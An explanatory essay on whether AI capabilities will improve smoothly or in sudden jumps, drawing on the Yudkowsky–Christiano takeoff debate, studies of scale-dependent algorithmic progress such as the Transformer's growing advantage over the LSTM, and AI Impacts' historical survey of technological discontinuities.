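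Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over how common such thresholds are. Yudkowsky accepted that some kind of precursor always exists, but denied that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights must have 95 percent of the final system's ability. He said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

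Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. If each neutron leads on average to k new neutrons in the next generation, and k is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), counting itself. The total is 20 when k is 0.95 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1, the reaction sustains itself and the total has no limit. Someone could see the threshold approaching by tracking the neutrons, but would get little warning if they waited for useful amounts of power.

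Christiano treats nuclear weapons as an exception to gradual improvement because physics gives a specific reason to expect a jump. He also makes an exception for projects so expensive that nobody can try a cheaper, less effective version. He thinks nobody has given a comparable reason to expect a jump in AI. Yudkowsky's best candidate for such a reason is the short evolutionary step between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas developers aim directly at making AI useful. Yudkowsky countered that a fairly small change to an ape brain still produced abilities across a huge range of tasks.

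Evolution suggests that small changes in design can have large effects. But AI developers have an incentive to build and sell partly successful versions, and this incentive has no counterpart in evolution. Steady progress is therefore more likely for AI than the comparison with chimpanzees implies, although a method could still do nothing useful until it is almost complete.

Christiano's argument is weaker when an idea has been neglected. Another commenter imagined a late nineteenth-century investor in the horse trade who correctly says that few new technologies completely replace an old one, and still loses everything to cars. Crude cars had existed for years but attracted little attention. Christiano answered that the change was slow, and that he expects better forms of AI to replace older ones in a similar way. The investor's mistake would have been to ignore available evidence.

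But a neglected method can improve very quickly once people take it seriously. Suppose researchers have tested a new learning algorithm with a thousandth of the training compute used for the leading models. If large companies switched to it, they could increase its training compute a thousandfold as soon as they had the software and chips ready. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that increase would take about 4.3 years. The jump would be smaller if the companies had invested earlier, which Christiano expects and Byrnes does not.

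### Continuous does not mean slow

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's definitions, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. When Yudkowsky predicted a fast rise, he meant weeks or hours. These definitions concern duration, whereas a discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend. A technology could jump once and then hardly improve for decades, or it could improve extremely fast along a smooth curve.

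Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of roughly 2.8 percent a year, while doubling in four years would take about 19 percent. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore involve far faster growth than any in the modern world economy.

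*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do the same work as people. Total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. The total almost doubled over those four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, yet steady growth takes AI from about 1 percent of total output to 75 percent in five years.

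If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output would have risen by about 12 percent over the previous four years, plus any growth in human output. This would therefore count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even though AI output had grown at a steady rate.

Yudkowsky objects that economic output could also fail to reflect a large rise in ability. Regulation and slow adoption might keep growth near its old trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around them. He points out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Smooth economic growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving smoothly.

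Christiano predicts that AI performance will grow fairly continuously, but he does not claim that the dangers will emerge gradually. Even steady growth could leave little time to respond. In the model where AI output triples every year, a government that waited until AI output was a ninth of human output would have only two years before the two were equal.

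## The case that a few large changes pay off gradually as computing power grows

Merge sort's advantage over insertion sort grows with the length of the list, even if nobody improves merge sort. Gundlach and colleagues think something similar happened with the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years after its introduction in 2017 because developers kept training larger models. The researchers, most of them at MIT, published their study in November 2025 and have since revised many of its numbers.

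Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain came from a long series of inventions, removing them should make a modern model far less efficient to train. In small models, removing them made surprisingly little difference.

### Undoing the improvements

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it matters. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. They replaced modern parts with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is an easy target, because a model with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of only half a percent.

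| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way to mark word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 times |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 times |
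| A newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 times |

None of these changes even doubled the model's efficiency. The team also noticed that papers introducing a technique usually reported larger gains from it than later comparisons did.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older parts at once. Testing the parts separately had implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though, because the modern version comes out 2.7 times as efficient when the gain is estimated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

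Replacing the LSTM mattered more, as the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the same loss. For changes that were hard to test at this size, the team used other people's estimates: a factor of 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

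The list may leave out some progress, especially since it stops in 2023. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to Byrnes's similar view of the period, credits the newer optimizer Muon with a twofold gain by itself. It also describes a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, across three families of models. Better training text could explain part of the HellaSwag gain, but even another factor of ten would leave most of the gap unexplained.

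### Two curves with different slopes

The team then trained models at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

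- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- 2017-style Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Moving from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer changed the exponent by 0.022. The later refinements changed it by only 0.004.

The Transformer's advantage grows with compute because the exponents differ. Ten times more compute cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by 14 percent and the 2017-style Transformer's by 19 percent. The LSTM needs about 21 times more compute to get a 19 percent cut. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage, measured as how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match it.

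The usual formula for the gain starts from the old algorithm's compute. For studying history, a more useful starting point is the compute K used to train a Transformer, which we can compare with the compute C an LSTM would have needed to reach the same reducible loss. The LSTM's reducible loss is pC^(−α), and the Transformer's is qK^(−β). Setting these equal, solving for C and dividing by K gives a gain of (p/q)^(1/α) × K^(β/α − 1).

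Take a 2017-style Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ operations. Its reducible loss is 74.9 × (10¹⁹)^(−0.089), or about 1.53. Setting 39.7 × C^(−0.067) equal to 1.53 shows that an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, 133 times as many. The same calculation at other scales gives:

| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 times |
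| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 133 times |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 | 6.0 × 10²³ | about 600 times |

Gundlach and colleagues also report that the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when they set a lower target loss. They estimate that switching to the Transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at the compute developers used in 2017.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

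The correction that Hoffmann and colleagues tested with Chinchilla was the other change that grew more valuable with scale. As compute grows, their loss formula calls for more training text and smaller models than the rule from Kaplan and colleagues.

The two rules give similar results at small scales. For 10¹⁹ operations, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 270 million parameters trained on 6.2 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives 230 million parameters and 7.3 billion tokens. The two models would perform almost equally well. For 10²³ operations, the Kaplan rule gives 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, following the Kaplan rule at this scale wastes about 85 percent of the compute.

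This helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of very expensive runs. Developers fixed it fairly soon after it began to matter.

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale they use for 2023. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that by 3.7, and the changes that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or roughly a doubling every year from 2012. Measured by logarithms, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88 percent of the total.

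The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The team suggests that better data, smaller innovations or errors in its own curves could explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold. Someone training models that small would have gained more from ten years of hardware improvement, which is 32-fold under Moore's law.

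### How the baseline changes the growth rate

If this account is right, algorithms can appear to improve steadily even when nobody is inventing new ones. Byrnes gives an example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If everyone adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only trains larger models, a measurement against the LSTM will show tenfold algorithmic progress from 2018 to 2025.

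This is why Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency gain grows 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM but not at all against a *dense* Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The gain over the LSTM grows as K^0.39, and compute increases about 3.5-fold a year. The models in the series are mixture-of-experts Transformers, which the team estimates are about twice as efficient as a dense Transformer at every scale, so the gain over a dense Transformer stays at about 2.

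The LSTM is a sensible baseline for measuring how much better off developers are than in 2012, but a poor one for predicting next year's inventions. A forecaster would be wrong to extend the 63 percent trend while assuming that compute will stop growing, because the predicted gains depend on that growth.

### Small models and a long extrapolation

The largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, counting the usual six operations per parameter per token. The estimate for 2023 therefore extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold gain probably relies on extending the LSTM's curve beyond the runs. Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 22,000-fold estimate, broadly accepts that gains depend on scale, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* he calls this extrapolation heroic. He notes that the dependence on scale could itself change at larger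 scales.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent, a change of less than 0.007, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their earlier estimate was 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two large changes accounted for most of it in all of these tests.

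The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might reduce the gap or even change the slope. For example, plain gradient descent long seemed unsuited to training Transformers, until researchers found that it performed much better with small batches of data. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

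The 2017 translation results provide a rough check on the 77-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for that period. On English-to-French translation, the larger Transformer scored higher than Google's LSTM-based system with a sixth of the compute, while the base version scored lower with 1/42 of the compute. The gain was therefore between 6-fold and 42-fold, less than the estimate, though Google's system already used attention and so was a stronger baseline than a plain LSTM. Earlier scaling studies also reached different results. Droppo and Elibol found a steeper scaling curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several translation designs, including one that combined the two.

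In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested different training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't do. They combined Transformer recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data gave a gain of 12 and better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

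The small gain from recipes fits the claim that refinements since the Transformer have added little at a fixed scale. But the gain from data is much larger than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed, so their account may give too much credit to the two large changes. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer material too. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A comparison of small models would miss most of that benefit.

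Reasoning training also falls outside the study. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than old algorithms becoming more effective at larger scale. The study's evidence is therefore strongest on the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM and much weaker on the causes of recent progress.

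### When a discovery arrives late

Even on the study's own figures, part of the Transformer's benefit was immediate. If its gain was already 77-fold in 2017 and reached 352-fold by 2023, developers could get the 77-fold gain as soon as they switched, and growth in compute then multiplied it by only 4.6.

If efficiency triples each year, a 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress, but that trend already includes the switch to the Transformer. The changes that don't depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. At that slower rate, the switch would equal 50 years of progress. At the frontier, where training compute was also growing about fivefold a year, it would equal about two and a half years of the combined progress. Given the translation results, the true gain was probably smaller.

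The gain would have been more abrupt if the discovery had come later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an algorithm that gives a threefold gain today but would give a hundredfold gain if someone found it years later, when training runs are larger. Similarly, if developers had used only LSTMs until 2023, switching to Transformers would have brought the 352-fold gain all at once.

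Forethought doubts that such a delay could last long. Even if a good Transformer would now be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, so researchers could hardly miss it. The fitted curves also suggest that the Transformer was easy to discover. They cross at about 3 × 10¹² operations, which a gaming graphics card can do in a fraction of a second, so the Transformer was better at almost any scale a researcher would try.

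Another algorithm might overtake the Transformer only above 10²² operations. It would then do worse in every experiment a small laboratory could run, and the laboratory would probably abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports University of Chicago research finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. The opposite mistake is also common. Ho cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones.

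Byrnes expects a small group to find the next major algorithm, but that is less likely if the algorithm works well only at large scale. The improvement would still begin gradually if a company tested new methods at its largest scale, because the company would see the new method match the Transformer before pulling ahead. A large jump would require developers to go far past the scale at which the two methods perform equally before anyone seriously tested the new one. That is possible when each test costs millions of dollars and the method has a record of failing in small models.

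### Progress with fixed compute

Forethought suspects that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale by treating the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. It cites two studies that found larger gains, which grew with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. The estimates are far apart, so the size of the effect is unclear, but if either study is right, a series of mixture-of-experts models would show somewhat growing gains even over a dense Transformer.

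Forethought also asks what would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing. Using figures from the first version of the paper, it compares a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold with one of 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would have come from the switch to the Transformer. This suggests that AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would improve their algorithms more slowly than past trends imply.

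But the same evidence makes the past a less reliable guide. Each new scale may make different algorithms worthwhile, and those that become useful at 10²⁷ or 10³² operations could be more numerous or more powerful than earlier ones. Researchers who stopped scaling up at that point might still have many improvements to find. Forethought therefore thinks dependence on scale could make rapid progress from software alone either more or less likely. Ho leans towards less likely because he expects the lack of additional compute to hold research back, but he doesn't rule it out.

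The question matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would set the limit at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because of an expectation that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. Patel and Han measured a combined gain from data and model recipes of only 1.57-fold a year in small models, which would come to about 9.5-fold over five years. If progress at a fixed scale is that slow, a limit would stay useful for much longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

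Forethought, by contrast, argues that if training runs keep growing, researchers would probably find better algorithms even under a plan to slow that work down, because larger runs would make the algorithms' advantages easier to notice. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes such a plan, with training runs growing from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that future algorithms, like the Transformer, will need large amounts of compute to show their full value. Byrnes expects an algorithm that would not, and he guesses that its training compute would be a fiftieth of the proposed limit.

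## How often technologies and algorithms have jumped before

Both sides have examples that suit them, such as the nuclear pile for Yudkowsky and the slow spread of cars for Christiano. A count of past cases is more useful because Christiano's argument relies on sudden jumps being rare. AI Impacts worked on such a count from about 2015 to 2020.

AI Impacts (2019) first gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts and a public offer of a reward. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises and noted their subjects. They never finished examining about fifty of the suggestions. The completed work covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to chess programs.

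For each trend, a researcher judged whether earlier progress looked linear, exponential or divided into distinct periods. They then calculated the average past rate and how many years early each new data point had arrived. A jump counted as "robust" only if it seemed clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, from 63 events. Only ten of these events caused a robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress.

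| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
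| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

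Of the other 53 events, five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The remaining 48 departed from the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to show that anything remarkable had happened. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, perhaps only because so little is known about earlier machines.

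The researchers were looking for abrupt cases and had asked other people to suggest them, so AI Impacts treats the results as a "loose upper bound" on how often an ordinary technology jumps. Even in this selection, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, and the researchers found none in the energy of particle accelerators or the capacity of transatlantic cables.

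The researchers may also have missed some jumps, since they studied some trends over short periods. Katja Grace wrote in a summary for AI Impacts that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Many of the trends suggested early on had proved to be smooth, but the team later found jumps where it wasn't necessarily looking for them.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) relied less on famous inventions in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, which used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors. They tracked the level that the best 1 percent of products reached in 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a rise of more than about 26 percent between one year's data and the next as a substantial advance. About 78 percent of such episodes lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an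 advance, the first gain made up an average of 79 percent of the total improvement.

The method partly explains the second result, because a period that must start with a large gain will often have its largest gain first. A 26 percent rise is also far smaller than most of the jumps in the table. Still, the study shows that growth can happen in a series of steps even when the long-run rate looks steady. Steps of this size may be normal even in fields that never have a century-sized jump.

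### What the largest jumps had in common

Some of the ten largest jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes and missiles could not compete for the transatlantic record until they had enough range. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest. The fastest transatlantic aircraft of 1945 had crossed at 288 knots. Even if rockets improved gradually, the first one to cross the ocean was bound to beat aircraft by a huge margin. Someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

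The jumps caused by nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed discoveries in basic physics. Penicillin was also a major scientific discovery, but the researchers found no jump from it, so new science doesn't always cause one.

Other jumps may have depended more on what someone was willing to build. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, while the previous known record was around one mile. AI Impacts suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. Its shells carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians.

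The gun's altitude was a poor measure of its military value, and jumps seem to be most common in measures of this kind. AI Impacts distinguished trends in single product features, such as height or ship size, from trends in product performance, which are closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person can gin in a day. Of 16 trends in product features, 13 had a jump of at least ten years, and 11 had one of at least a hundred. Of six trends in product performance, two had a jump of at least ten years, and none had one of at least a hundred.

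Competition could explain the difference. AI Impacts imagines that a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under that speed. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to about a hundred times as much to make it. The speed record might then jump, but buyers would also pay far more, so value for money would rise much less. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, with an enormous jump in energy per kilogram but no clear jump in energy per dollar. If the argument holds for AI, a sudden rise in one benchmark score is more likely than a sudden rise in what users get for their money.

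Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery, and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a sudden advance in learning algorithms would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even if the first jump was fairly small.

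### Chess programs and AlexNet

Only two of the completed case studies concern AI. One of them, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has programs play one another on standard hardware. The ratings follow the Elo scale, so a program rated 250 points above its opponent should score about 81 percent against it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that the best program's year-end rating rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year.

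The rating then jumped suddenly. AI Impacts originally dated the jump to 2007 and estimated that it equaled a little over five years of earlier progress, or slightly more than 250 points at 50 points a year. The later chess page dates the jump to 2008 and gives its size as four years of progress. The two estimates of size probably differ because the later method subtracts the year that passed between the two ratings.

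Part of the step came from hardware. A new version of the program Rybka took the lead just as the association introduced faster computers, and the average program gained 120 points. Subtracting those points leaves a gain of somewhat over 130 for the new program, or less than three years of progress at the old rate. But the old rate also included gains from faster hardware, which Grace thought was responsible for about half of all progress in chess. The other half was about 25 points a year, so the new program's gain again equaled about five years of progress.

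The step is below the ten-year threshold with either comparison, and AI Impacts found no jump above that threshold between 1984 and 2018. The step also doesn't fit the pattern of faster growth after a jump, since the ratings showed no clear further progress by 2013.

AlexNet is a closer example of one learning algorithm replacing another. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, and most of the field soon moved to similar networks. The best program in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The best error rate was about 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet's was 16.4 percent in 2012.

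The size of this jump depends on how one measures error. Cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent is harder than cutting it from 50 percent to 49 percent, so the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate may be a better measure of progress.

| Measure | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Jump after subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 years |
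| Logarithm of error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 years |
| 1 / error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 years |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds these to three, four and six years and concludes that AlexNet did not cause a ten-year discontinuity. But the earlier trend is based on only one year of change. If the best program of 2011 had made errors on 26.8 percent of images, one percentage point more than it did, the jump in the reciprocal of the error rate would have been almost 12 years, enough to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

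The method was not new in 2012 either. Grace quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of this type of network, who called the winners' method well established. He credited their success to very efficient code for graphics processors, which let them train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying improvements. AlexNet therefore supports the view that a method can exist for years before faster computation makes its advantage obvious. Even so, LeCun said that the contest results stunned the whole field.

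### Algorithms in general

Grace also examined algorithms for Go, logic problems, factoring, physics simulation, planning and machine learning. Where she could estimate the gains from both algorithms and hardware, those from algorithms were usually 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Progress tended to be fairly smooth over periods of several years. AI Impacts cautions that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning appears to have advanced faster since then.

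Smooth averages can hide large jumps on individual problems. One area Grace studied was *satisfiability*, the task of determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In contests, programs needed about 5 to 15 percent less time each year. But one problem that took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 took 0.21 seconds in 1996. Another took more than 3,000 seconds in 1998 and 2.9 seconds in 2001. These cases are extreme because the researcher who collected them wanted to show how fast the field was moving.

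Average progress was even smoother in mixed-integer programming, which searches for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Commercial programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, attribute part of this smoothness to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that a particular task will improve smoothly.

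Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found a much less regular record. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, grouped by the problem they solve. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case work grew more slowly with the size of the problem, as it does when merge sort replaces insertion sort. The families averaged just 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

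Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In those fast-improving families, the work required by the first algorithm typically grew exponentially, and a later algorithm avoided this. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year.

One of the largest jumps was in algorithms for building an optimal binary search tree, which arranges items so that a computer can find the most frequently used ones quickly. The simplest method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes roughly n² steps for n items, and Hu and Tucker published one that takes about n log n. If the exponential method takes 2ⁿ steps, the work for 100 items falls from about 10³⁰ steps to 10,000 and then to fewer than 700, ignoring constant factors. No exact method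 found since has a better growth rate.

Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent improvements with the smooth progress of hardware. However, their definition guarantees a record of separate steps, because it leaves out any change that reduces the work only by a constant factor. They were able to count constant factors for 65 percent of the algorithm families, and the total improvement was nearly the same when they did. They therefore probably didn't overstate the size of the gains, but this check doesn't show how smoothly working programs improved. Some theoretical advances never reach working programs. A 1990 method for multiplying matrices and its successors have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

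Unlike learning algorithms, these algorithms also have exact answers and often a provable limit on how far they can improve. *Algorithm Improvement*, a keynote talk on the same line of research, reports that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms whose growth rate cannot be improved. No comparable proof exists for learning from data. The many families that stopped improving are therefore poor evidence that learning algorithms will stop too.

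### Image recognition after AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Five networks set new records during that period.

| Network | Efficiency compared with AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
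| MobileNet (2017) | 11 times | 2.6 times |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21 times | 1.9 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25 times | 1.2 times |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44 times | 1.8 times |

GoogLeNet made the largest step, a 4.3-fold gain over AlexNet. At the average pace, a gain of that size takes about 2.8 years. GoogLeNet appeared about two years after AlexNet, so it was less than a year ahead of the trend. Hernandez and Brown credit the total gain to several innovations, including connections that skip layers, a way of rescaling signals during training and automated searches for better designs. This supports the view that improvement comes in many modest steps.

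The sizes of the steps are uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold and GoogLeNet's only about threefold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often altered a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, as much as most of the steps. The series begins with AlexNet, so it cannot show whether AlexNet was a jump in efficiency. It also measures progress in reaching an accuracy that had already been achieved, not progress at the frontier.

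Networks also became more accurate for a given amount of computation. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) reports that AlexNet used 1.42 billion operations per image and that its top prediction was correct for 56.5 percent of images. A 2018 network reached 74.7 percent with slightly fewer operations, and a 2019 network reached 79.1 percent with about the same number. Three networks are too few to show whether the improvement was smooth.

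### What a base rate can say

Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress measured on a logarithmic scale. In the trends AI Impacts studied, robust jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the previous rate accounted for 16 percent on average. The researchers selected for abrupt cases, which probably raised that average, so his guess is plausible.

Turning this record into a forecast is harder. The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would give a single measure about a 2 percent chance of one in twenty years. But 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. At that rate, a field that produces two new data points a year would have a 43 percent chance of at least one large jump among the 40 it produces in twenty years. That figure is probably much too high, because frequent records leave less room for each one to be far ahead of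 the last. Even so, the estimate depends so much on whether jumps are counted by years or by data points that the record does little to narrow the forecast without a good reason to choose one.

Explosives could make a jump worth a century of progress because they had improved so slowly, becoming only about four times as powerful for their weight in the thousand years before nuclear weapons. If AI training efficiency triples every year, a century of progress would multiply it by about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No learning algorithm could achieve that in one jump, because GPT-4's entire training run took only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Smaller jumps are more relevant to AI, and both AI case studies included one worth roughly three to six years of progress. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such jumps happen, but they suggest that jumps of this size are not extraordinary.

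Another objection is that the investigation leaves out new measures that start from zero, as when someone builds the first roller coaster. Human-level AI might also be the first of its kind and perform very well from the start. AI Impacts replies that any important new ability should also affect some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. If it caused no jump there, the new ability would matter much less. This is a good reason to track broad measures, but it doesn't show that they will rise smoothly.

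Intelligence might also differ from other technologies because it depends on one simple method, as Byrnes believes. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

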